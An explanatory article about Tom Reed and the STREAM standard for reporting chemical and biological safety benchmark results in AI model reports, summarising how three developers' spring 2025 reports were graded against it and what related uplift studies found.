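# Tom Reed on how AI developers report chemical and biological safety tests

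## Tom Reed's work and the problem it addresses

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone make or use a chemical or biological weapon. Most of these companies publish the results, in varying detail, in a document that accompanies the model. Tom Reed, a former AI governance researcher who now hosts a podcast, worked on what those documents should contain. He wrote STREAM, A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, with seven co-authors, and it came out in August 2025. He is also the first author of an October 2025 paper that compares three companies' documents with that standard. Both papers concern chemical and biological misuse, which people in the field shorten to "ChemBio".

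### Career

Reed has a bachelor's and a master's degree in history from Cambridge and an MSc in psychology from University College London. He worked on the Testing team of the UK AI Security Institute, where he helped deliver pre-deployment evaluations, which are tests of new models before release. The institute is a government body and, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, mainly evaluates general-purpose language models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to a note above Geoffrey Irving's *Why I joined AISI*.

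He then joined the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists him among the last three of eleven Research Scholars to arrive in 2025, and the STREAM paper gives GovAI as his affiliation. GovAI counts STREAM as part of its work on threat modelling, the study of who might use AI to cause harm and how.

Descriptions of Reed as a current GovAI scholar are out of date. They match a staff biography, GovAI's *Tom Reed*, that was still online in February 2026. By 29 June 2026 he had recorded an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast as its "new host". By August his contributor biography, Lawfare's *Tom Reed*, described him as the podcast's co-host and listed GovAI and the institute as past roles. His entry in 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* agrees. Tom Reed is a common name, but all three biographies list the same degrees and the same two earlier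 employers, so they clearly describe the same person.

In the June episode, Reed interviewed Irving, who had been chief scientist at the AI Security Institute. Reed asked what Irving could do at the institute that he could not do at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and what the institute should do in the years before superintelligence. Irving said its work should include testing for dangerous capabilities, which he thinks requires both research skill and closeness to national security agencies. He also called for governments to slow AI development now. Reed's questions show what he wanted to hear about but are poor evidence of his own views. His published research is a better guide, though he shares its claims with his co-authors.

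### Model reports and the tests in them

A model report, also called a "model card" or "system card", is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. The term "model card" comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that proposed a format for publishing basic facts about a model and its performance. Reports from the large AI companies now cover much more than that, and the companies cite the test results in them when they claim that a model is safe enough to release.

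The relevant tests are dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Many leading companies have committed to running them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that these tests are a key part of the companies' own safety policies, their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

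One of several methods evaluators use is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which they score the model. A question might ask the model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. The score is usually a percentage. A benchmark is cheap to repeat and can be given to several models. Benchmarks directly measure only the model's answers, so a reader still has to judge how much good answers would help someone trying to do harm.

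A human uplift study gets closer to answering that question by measuring people. Some participants work on a task with the model, others use ordinary tools such as internet search, and the researchers compare how well each group does. Many of these studies assign participants at random, as a drug trial does, so that the researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the model. In red teaming, experts probe the model in an open-ended way and follow up on whatever looks worrying. They can find problems nobody thought to write a question about, but the findings depend heavily on who did the probing and for how long.

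One model report may contain all of these. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* listed the ChemBio tests in the report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4: a trial of uplift in acquiring bioweapons, red teaming by outside experts, and several benchmarks on virology and laboratory biology. For DeepSeek's R1 it listed "None". STREAM covers only benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues chose benchmarks because they are common in model reports and differ enough in method from the other tests to need their own rules.

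### The case for a reporting standard

AI companies offer test results as the reason for saying that their models do not pose a serious ChemBio risk. Whether the results support that claim depends on how the company ran the tests. McCaslin and colleagues argue for STREAM because, they contend, many model reports give too little information about the procedure, the output, or how the results informed the company's judgment of the model.

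The omissions matter because a low score can have several explanations. The model may lack the ability. The testers may have failed to draw out its best performance (a task called "elicitation") because they used poor prompts or too little computing effort. Or the model may have refused to answer because its safeguards were switched on, in which case the score is little guide to what a user could get from it after bypassing them. Only the first explanation is reassuring, and readers cannot tell from a percentage alone which one applies. High scores can also be hard to interpret. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work on companies that announced results "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were.

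Other critics had reached similar conclusions. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that OpenAI did not try to explain why it thought its o3 model lacked dangerous biological capabilities. It also says that Google DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not say what would change its mind. Readers could not tell whether the company believed the model was weaker than a human expert, or that it would be safe even if it were stronger.

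One of the examples in the STREAM paper is less convincing. McCaslin and colleagues write that some reports modify published benchmarks substantially without clearly explaining the changes, and they cite OpenAI's o3 report. OpenAI had changed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. Two months after the STREAM paper, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, commended OpenAI for flagging this change "very clearly" and instead criticized its handling of a different test. The general complaint still holds, but in August 2025 it rested largely on readings of individual reports. Luca Righetti, who co-wrote both papers, had done some of those readings. The comparison that Reed and colleagues first posted on 23 October went through three reports criterion by criterion.

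McCaslin and colleagues expect several benefits from fuller reporting. Governments and outside experts could avoid both too much caution and too little, and could anticipate dangerous capabilities in time to prepare safeguards and defences. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which developers often cannot withdraw after release. Evaluators could check and build on each other's methods in what is still a young field. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they treat safety as a science, and many model reports look like scientific papers. McCaslin and colleagues argue that developers should therefore give other people enough information to scrutinise their claims and try to repeat the work, since this is what makes scientific claims credible. They concede that even a very detailed report may not permit full replication, because the model version, the software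 around it or the test itself may be private.

Companies write model reports on tight commercial schedules, and several in-house teams and outside contractors may each run some of the tests, so people forget things. A shared list of what to include could reduce errors and perhaps even save time. This practical argument seems the easiest part of the case for a company to accept, because it doesn't assume that anyone is hiding anything.

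### Precedents and warnings

Other fields have tried the same remedy. In clinical medicine, the CONSORT guidelines set out what researchers should report about a trial. Social scientists have taken up preregistration, in which they publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. In machine learning, the NeurIPS conference introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 that requires authors to describe their models, data, code and experimental procedures. McCaslin and colleagues call it perhaps the most successful effort of its kind in the field. The STREAM paper accepts that not every lesson will carry over, but it does not dwell on the difference in enforcement, which is that a conference can reject a paper, while a company that publishes its own model report faces no such gatekeeper.

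Researchers had already proposed transparency reports for large AI models, "audit cards" that describe the circumstances of an evaluation, and checklists for running evaluations rigorously. McCaslin and colleagues drew on this work, but they thought none of it covered the whole evaluation process in a form that a company could easily apply to a model report, so they set out to create something that did.

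They draw their warnings from industries that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. The pharmaceutical company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, while many patients faced a substantial cardiovascular risk. They also mention tobacco, asbestos and energy companies.

Vioxx is the closer parallel, because the harm came from data that the company had and outsiders did not see clearly. Volkswagen rigged the test, and a company willing to do that could also falsify a reporting checklist. The evidence McCaslin and colleagues present against AI developers is milder and mostly concerns missing detail. They do cite more questionable practices in general capability testing, where companies have tried several model variants to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their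 models with competitors' outdated scores. They suggest that similar behaviour might one day appear in safety testing, but do not claim that it already has.

### How STREAM was made

The standard grew out of a checklist that Righetti published in 2024, before he joined GovAI, for analysing companies' reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. Three lead authors each extended it independently, noting recurring shortcomings in recent model reports and adding the details they had found most useful for interpreting a result. They then compared their drafts and combined them into one.

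Reed is fifth of the eight authors. Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher, comes first, and Righetti, the corresponding author, comes last. Jide Alaga and Chris Painter work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Rishi Bommasani is at Stanford. Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe are at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Some version of its virology test appears in all three of the reports that Reed and colleagues later examined. Nedungadi and Donoughe therefore helped write rules for reporting benchmarks while belonging to an organisation that builds them, so they know first-hand what readers need to be told but are not disinterested.

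Before drafting, McCaslin and colleagues limited the first version of STREAM to ChemBio because governments have long studied this kind of misuse, and because there seemed to be more agreement about which AI capabilities would be worrying there than in most other areas. They also decided that the standard would assess how tests are reported, not how good the tests are. A company could therefore comply even if its test was badly flawed, as long as its report gave readers enough information to spot the flaws. They state explicitly that nobody should use STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe.

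Reed and his co-authors set four goals for the standard. First, companies should not be able to comply superficially. To prevent this, they replaced vague prompts with specific ones. For example, instead of asking how the developer made the test, they ask about the experience of the people who wrote it and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Second, compliance should add little work beyond what a rigorous evaluation already takes. They checked this by writing sample answers, and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Third, the standard should not push companies into publishing dangerous or proprietary information. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, an independent body can see it and vouch for it publicly. Fourth, different readers who apply the standard to the same report should mostly reach the same conclusions.

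These goals conflict. The more specific a question is, the harder it is to answer with empty words, but the more likely it is to take time or touch on something sensitive. The authors took the draft to 23 outside experts from government, civil society, academia and the AI companies, chosen for their experience with transparency standards, ChemBio test design or research on ChemBio misuse. They adapted or removed criteria that people flagged as potentially sensitive, and they adjusted the standard after hearing from companies and outside evaluators about the burden. Some of the advice therefore came from companies whose reports the standard would be used to grade. That probably made the standard more practical, but it may also have made it less demanding, and readers can't tell from the published account by how much.

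As a last check on consistency, five people used a nearly finished version to score two recent model reports. The authors clarified the wording in response. Version 1 has 28 criteria.

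## What the standard asks a report to say

STREAM's 28 criteria fall into six categories: threat relevance, test construction and grading, elicitation, model performance, baseline performance, and the interpretation of results. No test has to meet all 28, because some criteria are alternatives. For instance, a developer has to describe human graders only if it used them. A multiple-choice benchmark with a human baseline (people's score on the same test) has to meet 20.

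Each criterion has two levels. A developer that supplies only the "minimum" partially complies. "Full credit" requires more, usually the numbers, reasons or caveats behind the minimum.

### Threat relevance

A developer must first describe its threat model: who might cause harm, by what route, and which AI capability would help them. In an example that McCaslin and colleagues invented, the developer worries about a small group with at most undergraduate science degrees and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. A test of laboratory troubleshooting is much more relevant to that threat than a test of textbook knowledge. Readers who do not know which threat the developer had in mind may take a low score on the textbook test as a sign that the model would give little help in the laboratory. For full credit, the developer must also justify using the test to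 measure the capability and note any major gap between the two.

The next criterion concerns what a score can prove. At minimum, the developer must say whether the test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, or that the test plays no part in its risk assessment. For full credit, the developer must also give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, explain why it chose them, and say when it did so. If the test's designers interpret scores differently, the developer must say that too.

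The paper illustrates this with an imaginary multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices (science undergraduates) score 60%. The developer uses 60% as a rule-out threshold, treating any lower score as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. It reasons that picking an answer from a list is much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a model that cannot match novices on the easy task is very unlikely to manage the hard one. A model could do well on the easy task and still be little help in practice, so the developer treats a score of 60% or more as only some evidence of the capability and a reason to test further. The developer also acknowledges as a weakness that about 30% of the questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most misuse would probably not involve.

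If the model scores 64% and the developer fixed the threshold at 60% before the test, the developer has to investigate further. If it fixed no threshold, it can look at the 64%, decide that 70% is more sensible, and find a respectable argument for that number. Both reports would contain a score, a threshold and a reason, so readers could tell them apart only if they knew when the developer chose the threshold. STREAM does not forbid choosing it after the test. A developer that discloses this can still get full credit, and readers then know to trust the result less. But readers have to trust the developer about the timing unless it registered the threshold with an outside party in advance, as the imaginary developer did.

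The remaining criterion in this category requires a sample question and answer, with sensitive parts blacked out if necessary. For full credit the developer must say whether the sample is typical, since an unusually hard one would make an easy test look demanding.

### Test construction and grading

Nine criteria cover how evaluators built and graded the test. The developer must give the number of questions and, if it used only part of a longer test, explain how it picked them. Otherwise readers might compare a score on the hardest questions with someone else's score on the whole test. It must also give the answer format, because multiple-choice questions let a model guess or pick up on clues in the wording. Finally, it must disclose any departure from the method the test's designers recommend.

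Readers also need to know who wrote the answer key and whether anyone checked it. On some biology benchmarks, models' scores have levelled off well below 100%, which suggests errors in the key. A reader who assumes 100% is attainable would see room for improvement where there may be none. An overly rigid key can also mark good answers wrong and make a capable model look weak.

The other six criteria apply only to open-ended answers. If people graded the answers, the developer should describe the graders' qualifications, the instructions they followed, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how closely they agreed with each other. If another AI model did the grading, the developer should name it, describe its instructions, and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automated grader. Automated graders sometimes give higher grades to models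 from their own family, so without these details a reader could credit a model's ability for a score that came from lenient grading.

### Elicitation and model performance

Three criteria cover elicitation. The developer must say which version it tested, which safeguards were active, and whether anyone tried to get around them. It must also describe the prompts, the tools, and the number of attempts per question. Without these details, a reader might assume that a score belongs to the released model when it belongs to an earlier, weaker version. If the developer did not test the released version, it must estimate the difference in capability to get full credit. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards, partly because removing safeguards does not always raise the score. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored higher on two ChemBio tests with its safeguards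 in place.

Three more criteria cover the scores. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to usually be the most informative, because a single dangerous answer may matter even if the typical answer is harmless. The developer must also give a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of test runs. If a model gets 58% on a test of 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 68%. A reader who saw only the 58% might wrongly conclude that the model was clearly below the 60% threshold.

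The developer must also say whether it repeated the test under substantially different conditions and, if so, what happened. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, but reaches 63.7% with extra supporting software, more computing effort and the best of five attempts. The 60% rule belongs to a different imaginary test, but if that rule applied here, the developer could rule out the capability based on the first score but not the second. The checklist in the paper's appendix goes further than the main text on this point. For full credit, the developer must confirm whether it has reported the highest score from any condition and say whether it checked if the model had seen the questions during training.

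### Baseline performance

A score of 60% means little to a reader who doesn't know how people score on the same test. If the developer compares the model with people, it must report how many took the test, their qualifications, their scores, how long they had and what resources they could use. Full credit also requires details such as how the developer recruited and motivated them. "Expert" could mean a virologist or someone with a general biology degree, and readers who assume the experts were virologists may overestimate a model that only beat people with general biology degrees. Experts who are rushed or poorly motivated also score lower than they could, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

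A developer that has no human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as expert opinion or the scores of earlier models. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons between models can have a ratchet effect, in which each new model may look only slightly better than the last while the absolute level of capability becomes worrying.

### Interpretation of results

The last five criteria cover how the developer got from the evidence to a decision. The developer must state its conclusion about the model's ChemBio capability or risk and what it did as a result, such as which safeguards it added. For full credit, it must also say which tests counted most. Otherwise, readers might assume that a prominent benchmark was decisive when the developer relied mainly on red teaming.

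The developer must also state a falsification condition, a result that would have changed its conclusion about risk. The imaginary developer lists five possible findings, such as the model beating the average expert on at least two benchmarks, and says that any three would have raised the model's risk level. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether any result would have changed the developer's conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered the condition in advance.

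Users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release, so the developer must say how performance might improve over the next three to six months, and also over 12 to 24 months if it releases the model's weights. Otherwise readers might assume the pre-release score is the most the model can achieve. The developer must also say how much time the relevant staff had to consider the results before release, and whether there were any notable uncertainties or disagreements. In the invented example, three of the eight members of the safety team dissent, which the official conclusion alone would not reveal.

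### The costs of the design

STREAM counts only what appears in the model report. A developer that uses a published benchmark gets no credit for the human baseline in the benchmark's own paper unless the model report repeats the figures. This gives readers all the evidence in one place, but it makes reports longer. Readers may also be able to find a missing item elsewhere in a few minutes, so a gap in a report is weak evidence that the company is hiding something.

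Specific questions make superficial compliance harder, but they do not suit every test. Some requirements therefore apply only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has ignored a requirement that applies. To limit the burden on developers, the standard mostly requires brief descriptions, lets them give shared details once, and includes a template. These descriptions may still be too brief for an outsider to judge how thorough the work was.

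Because STREAM aims for criteria on which two graders would usually agree, it is limited in how far it can judge a report's reasoning. Graders can agree fairly easily on whether a report gives a reason for its threshold, but they would disagree more often about whether the reason was good, so the criteria mostly cover whether a reason is given. A weak argument can therefore count as a justification, and the grades that Reed and colleagues later gave measure disclosure in this sense.

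### Well-reported tests can still mislead

A developer can thus report a bad test perfectly. How much this matters depends on how good the tests are. In June 2025, two months before STREAM appeared, the research organisation Epoch AI examined the biological tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* Some of the problems it found were in the reporting. In an uplift trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic measured improvement as a multiple of an internet-only baseline of 25% and set one of its risk thresholds at five times that baseline. Epoch AI could not tell whether this meant a score of 125%, because Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores, an omission that one more sentence might have fixed.

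Other problems were in the tests themselves. In ProtocolQA, models must find errors that the test's designers planted in published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Better reporting would let readers see this weakness but would not fix it. Epoch AI also found that models were close to the top score on most public biology benchmarks. It considered a poor score reassuring but a high score "highly ambiguous", the same asymmetry as in the 60% example. As models improve, more of their scores become ambiguous, so readers learn less about the danger even when the scores are fully reported.

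Models still had room to improve on one benchmark, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The best model at the time scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Epoch AI thought this gave some support to the idea that models could help amateurs. Sceptics reply that making a weapon also takes manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which written tests barely assess. Epoch AI suspected that the sceptics overstated the importance of manual skill, but agreed that answering them would probably take trials in real laboratories. Overall, it found no strong evidence that AI enables amateurs to make bioweapons, but it judged that Anthropic was largely right to adopt stricter safeguards as a precaution because the tests could not rule out the danger.

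*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of that kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They chose the models for their scores on benchmarks including ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test, and the models' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed all three tasks in the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

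The result leaves open whether LLMs made a difference. Only nine people completed the sequence, far fewer than the researchers had planned for, and they calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers estimated that LLMs multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

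Even so, high benchmark scores did not lead to a large gain in the laboratory. One possible reason is that novices cannot always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

On computer-based tasks, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them. The study was small, with ten people on the written and multiple-choice tasks and 47 on the programming tasks. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that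 LLMs may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That seems fair, though the two studies also differed in participants and tasks.

If it is right, the most important sentence in a benchmark report may be the one about how the test differs from real laboratory work. STREAM requires that sentence only for full credit and only "where applicable", which leaves much to the developer's judgment. The work on this question also involves many of the same people. Righetti is an author of both STREAM and the laboratory trial, Nedungadi and Donoughe co-wrote the study by Zhang and colleagues, and Epoch AI thanks Righetti and Donoughe for feedback.

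### Reporting human uplift studies

Appendix B of the STREAM paper gives preliminary advice on reporting uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed experts who had run such studies, and direct researchers to the rules that medicine and the social sciences already use for experiments on people.

Much of the advice concerns the choice of task. Researchers may have to use a harmless substitute for a dangerous agent, or study learning over days when a real attacker might have months. They can examine one step closely or a whole process more loosely. No choice is right for every study, so Appendix B recommends that researchers explain how they designed the task, whether they consulted specialists, and what the study cannot show. Many interviewees strongly doubted that tasks done entirely on paper or on a computer could stand in for real threats. The gap between the two 2026 studies gives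 that doubt some support.

Researchers should also define the people they meant to study and say how they recruited participants. An AI company's own employees are convenient, but they may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and colleagues may help each other. Hong and colleagues defined a novice as someone with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods.

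Small samples are common because these studies are expensive, and Appendix B asks researchers to state clearly what their samples can detect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with OpenAI's o1 and says it was too small for statistically significant results. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection acknowledges a similar limitation in a small trial in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus. It also discloses that it excluded one participant who did not finish, and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

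A report also needs to explain its comparison group. Reflection compared its model with another AI model, Kimi K3, to find out how much risk the release would add. A small difference in such a trial could mean that both models help a great deal. When the comparison group is supposed to use only the internet, its members may still get AI help from search engines that now include AI answers, or from chatbots at home. Appendix B advises researchers to monitor for this and report what they find. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's computers, but four of its 76 members still reported occasional AI use. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

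Results also depend on how well people use the AI. Under Appendix B, researchers should report participants' AI experience and training, which models they could use, and whether safeguards were on. According to the appendix, training only the AI group could also teach that group some biology and inflate the difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues gave everyone the same four-hour course before assigning them to groups. Some participants still hardly used the models. Those who used them more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyse this way.

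## How reports are graded and what the grading found

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that outsiders could also use it to grade model reports. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti graded three reports from spring 2025 and found that the companies had left out much of the information the standard specifies, though the omissions often differed between companies.

### The scoring system

For each criterion that applies to a test, a grader gives the report one point, half a point or nothing. A report earns half a point if it meets only the minimum requirement, and a full point if it also includes all or most of the details listed for full credit. Graders score each benchmark separately, but they can apply the five criteria on interpreting results once to the whole report, because a company usually bases its conclusion on several tests.

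A developer that leaves out any part of the minimum for partial credit scores zero on that criterion, even if it includes extra details from the full-credit list. For elicitation, the minimum covers prompts, sampling, tools and scaffolding (the software built around the model). A company that describes its prompts and tools at length but never mentions sampling scores zero, the same as one that writes nothing. A report may therefore contain useful information even where it scores zero.

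McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. They included the middle grade to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. Every criterion carries the same weight, so a developer loses as much for omitting the number of questions as for omitting the result that would have changed its conclusion. A total score is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what is missing.

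### How the authors graded the reports

Reed and colleagues chose OpenAI's report on o3, released on 16 April 2025, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). For practical reasons, they limited the selection to three reports, one per company. Each report had to be public, cover a model that was at the frontier when released, and come from a company that had voluntarily committed to testing for ChemBio risk. It also had to contain enough about those tests to compare with the STREAM standard. The grades describe what the companies chose to disclose before STREAM existed.

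For most tests, two authors first graded independently. Each broke a criterion into its elements, noted which text, tables or figures in the model report supported each element, chose a grade and wrote a brief rationale. All three authors then met to review every grade. They resolved most disagreements by consensus and settled the few that remained by majority vote. If a company had withheld a detail as sensitive, they gave credit for it only if the company had said so and an independent party had vouched for it.

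The authors then sent each company's safety team a summary of the grades and the reasons for them, and invited objections. They considered the objections but decided the final grades themselves. Five days after first posting the paper, they added a spreadsheet of the detailed grades and rationales.

The one exception to this procedure was the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. They were short of time, so only one analyst did the first round of grading, although all three authors discussed the report in detail before settling its grades. One person is more likely than two to overlook a sentence that would have earned credit, which matters because Gemini's report did worst. But its score was low enough that one or two missed details would not change the overall picture.

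### The results

Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, eight were fully met by at least one test in the reports, and another eight were met only partially. No report met the other seven, even partially.

These figures make the companies' reporting look better than it is, because they combine the best grade that any test received on each criterion, which the paper calls "Best Current Practice". A hypothetical report that matched this combination would earn 12 of 23 points on STREAM's scale, from eight full points and eight half points, and the individual tests scored lower.

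| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partially met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset (highest count in this report) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and weapons-of-mass-destruction proxy test (joint highest count in this report) | 5 of 19 | 26% |
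| Best grades from all three combined | All tests | 16 of 23 | 70% |

The comparison counts 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria, almost certainly because it counts only one set of criteria from each pair of alternatives. Human graders and automated graders have three criteria each, so counting one set would remove three. A human baseline has three criteria and other points of comparison have two, so counting only the baseline set would remove two more.

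The same arithmetic explains two of the totals in the table. A multiple-choice test needs no grader, so without a human baseline it has 19 applicable criteria, as Gemini's tests do. An open-ended test without a human baseline has 22, as o3's long-form questions do. The other two totals are puzzling. The paper gives OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA 20 criteria, but it was open-ended and would be expected to have 23 with a human baseline. The paper gives LAB-Bench 23, but its questions are normally multiple choice, which would give 20. If the two totals were swapped by mistake, Anthropic's best test would come out ahead of OpenAI's ProtocolQA, so the difference between 55% and 48% should not carry much weight.

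The difference between the combined figure and the individual tests shows that companies often omitted information that a competitor had published. All three, for instance, used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its result, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Reed and colleagues call such omissions "low hanging fruit". A company could fix some of them by copying a few facts, such as the number of questions, from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

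### Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores

The paper gives three examples in which a little more information would have changed what a reader could conclude. In the first, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Its chart showed the new model doing somewhat better on each of six tests, so readers could tell that the Gemini family was improving but not whether its abilities had become worrying.

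Reed and colleagues took human expert scores from three earlier papers and added them to Google DeepMind's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They regard a score below expert level as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, and by that measure none of the tests clearly ruled it out. Readers could not have learned this from the original chart. The three papers were all available before Google DeepMind published its report, so adding the scores would have taken little work.

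One of the six comparisons is uneven, as acknowledged in a caption. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer to a question, while Gemini only had to pick one answer from a list. This makes Gemini look stronger relative to the experts than it was.

### The virology test on which o3 did not improve

The second example involves the same difference in format. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

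OpenAI had used the easier format, with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later tested o3 and o1 in the format it recommends, where a model must identify all the correct answers and no wrong ones. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer get higher scores on it. If so, the identical results in OpenAI's test hid a real improvement.

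The drop from 59% to 44% has more than one possible cause, because OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. The comparison between the two models is more reliable, since both took the same version each time. It would be stronger if the paper gave a margin of error for the nine-point gap.

The format also affects comparisons with people. On the harder version, o3's 44% is about twice the expert average of 22.1%. A reader who knew only that the scores came from "the Virology Capabilities Test" could easily compare the expert average with o3's 59% on the easier version instead, and conclude that o3 scored nearly three times as high.

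OpenAI stated in its report that the test was "single select multiple choice", and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the report came out. OpenAI did not explain how the format might affect the result, though it evidently knew how to, since it gave such an explanation for ProtocolQA in the same report. The example is better evidence of how much a format can matter than of poor conduct by OpenAI.

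### Anthropic's private test

In the third example, Anthropic's report included a private benchmark of 33 questions that readers could not look up. The paper credits the benchmark to the consultancy Deloitte. Anthropic said it covered biological weapons and specific steps in making them, but gave no sample question.

Reed and colleagues point out that this description could fit very different tests. The questions might ask a model to recall facts, or to reason and plan. They might be precise or open to interpretation, and a good answer might be a summary or a detailed technical account. A high score on factual recall would be much less worrying than a high score on detailed planning. Anthropic gave the number of questions, which doesn't show what the test measured but does let a reader estimate the statistical uncertainty. For a score near 50% on 33 questions, the 95% confidence interval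 extends about 17 percentage points either way.

Companies have two plausible reasons to keep questions private. A question might contain dangerous information, or it might end up in future models' training data and spoil the test. The authors answer that a company can black out the most sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. They also argue that publishing one question is much less likely to spoil the test than publishing the whole set.

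These answers are persuasive for most tests, though when a test has only 33 questions, each one a company publishes reveals a larger share of it. Readers could still tell from a heavily redacted question whether the test calls for a fact or a plan. None of the three reports included a sample question from any ChemBio benchmark, even the public ones.

### Elicitation and falsification

The authors highlight two more of the seven criteria that no report met: a sufficient description of elicitation and a falsification condition. They suggest that companies may not have thought about these items, or that something may have discouraged them from publishing.

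The second explanation is plausible for elicitation, because details of how to get the most out of a model could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they can and show the rest to an independent party. They acknowledge that many reports contain basic information about elicitation, so reports fail this criterion partly because STREAM's minimum is all-or-nothing.

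The criterion is still reasonable. OpenAI itself cautioned in its o3 report that test results are a lower bound on what a model might do, and without a fuller description readers cannot judge how far above that bound the model's real ability might be. The UK AI Security Institute similarly advises evaluators to describe each evaluation separately and say what elicitation they carried out. This support is not wholly independent, because Reed used to work there.

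Companies had at least considered what to keep private. In March 2025, before any of the three reports came out, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described its member firms' early thinking in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers*. The brief sorts information from biological safety tests into what firms should tell the public, share only with trusted experts, or keep to themselves. It takes a precautionary approach, so a firm unsure about a detail would tend to withhold it.

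Secrecy explains the missing falsification conditions less well, because a company can often say which scores would have worried it without publishing anything dangerous. Two of the companies already had some of what they needed to do this. OpenAI's safety policy refers to "indicative thresholds", set in advance, which suggest that a model may have reached a worrying level of capability. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks, but a reader of its report could see that a model had crossed one and still not know whether crossing two or three would have changed the company's conclusion.

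The main objection is that companies weigh many kinds of evidence together and that the science is too young for a fixed formula. Reed and colleagues accept this. They ask only that a company publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than it expected. The company could still change its interpretation as it learned more.

A condition that a company can revise will not bind it, but readers could still compare the final decision with the earlier statement and ask why the company changed its mind. That seems a reasonable compromise, although its value depends on how specific the statement is. A promise to reconsider if "several tests" gave "concerning" results would help readers very little.

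### How much weight the grades can bear

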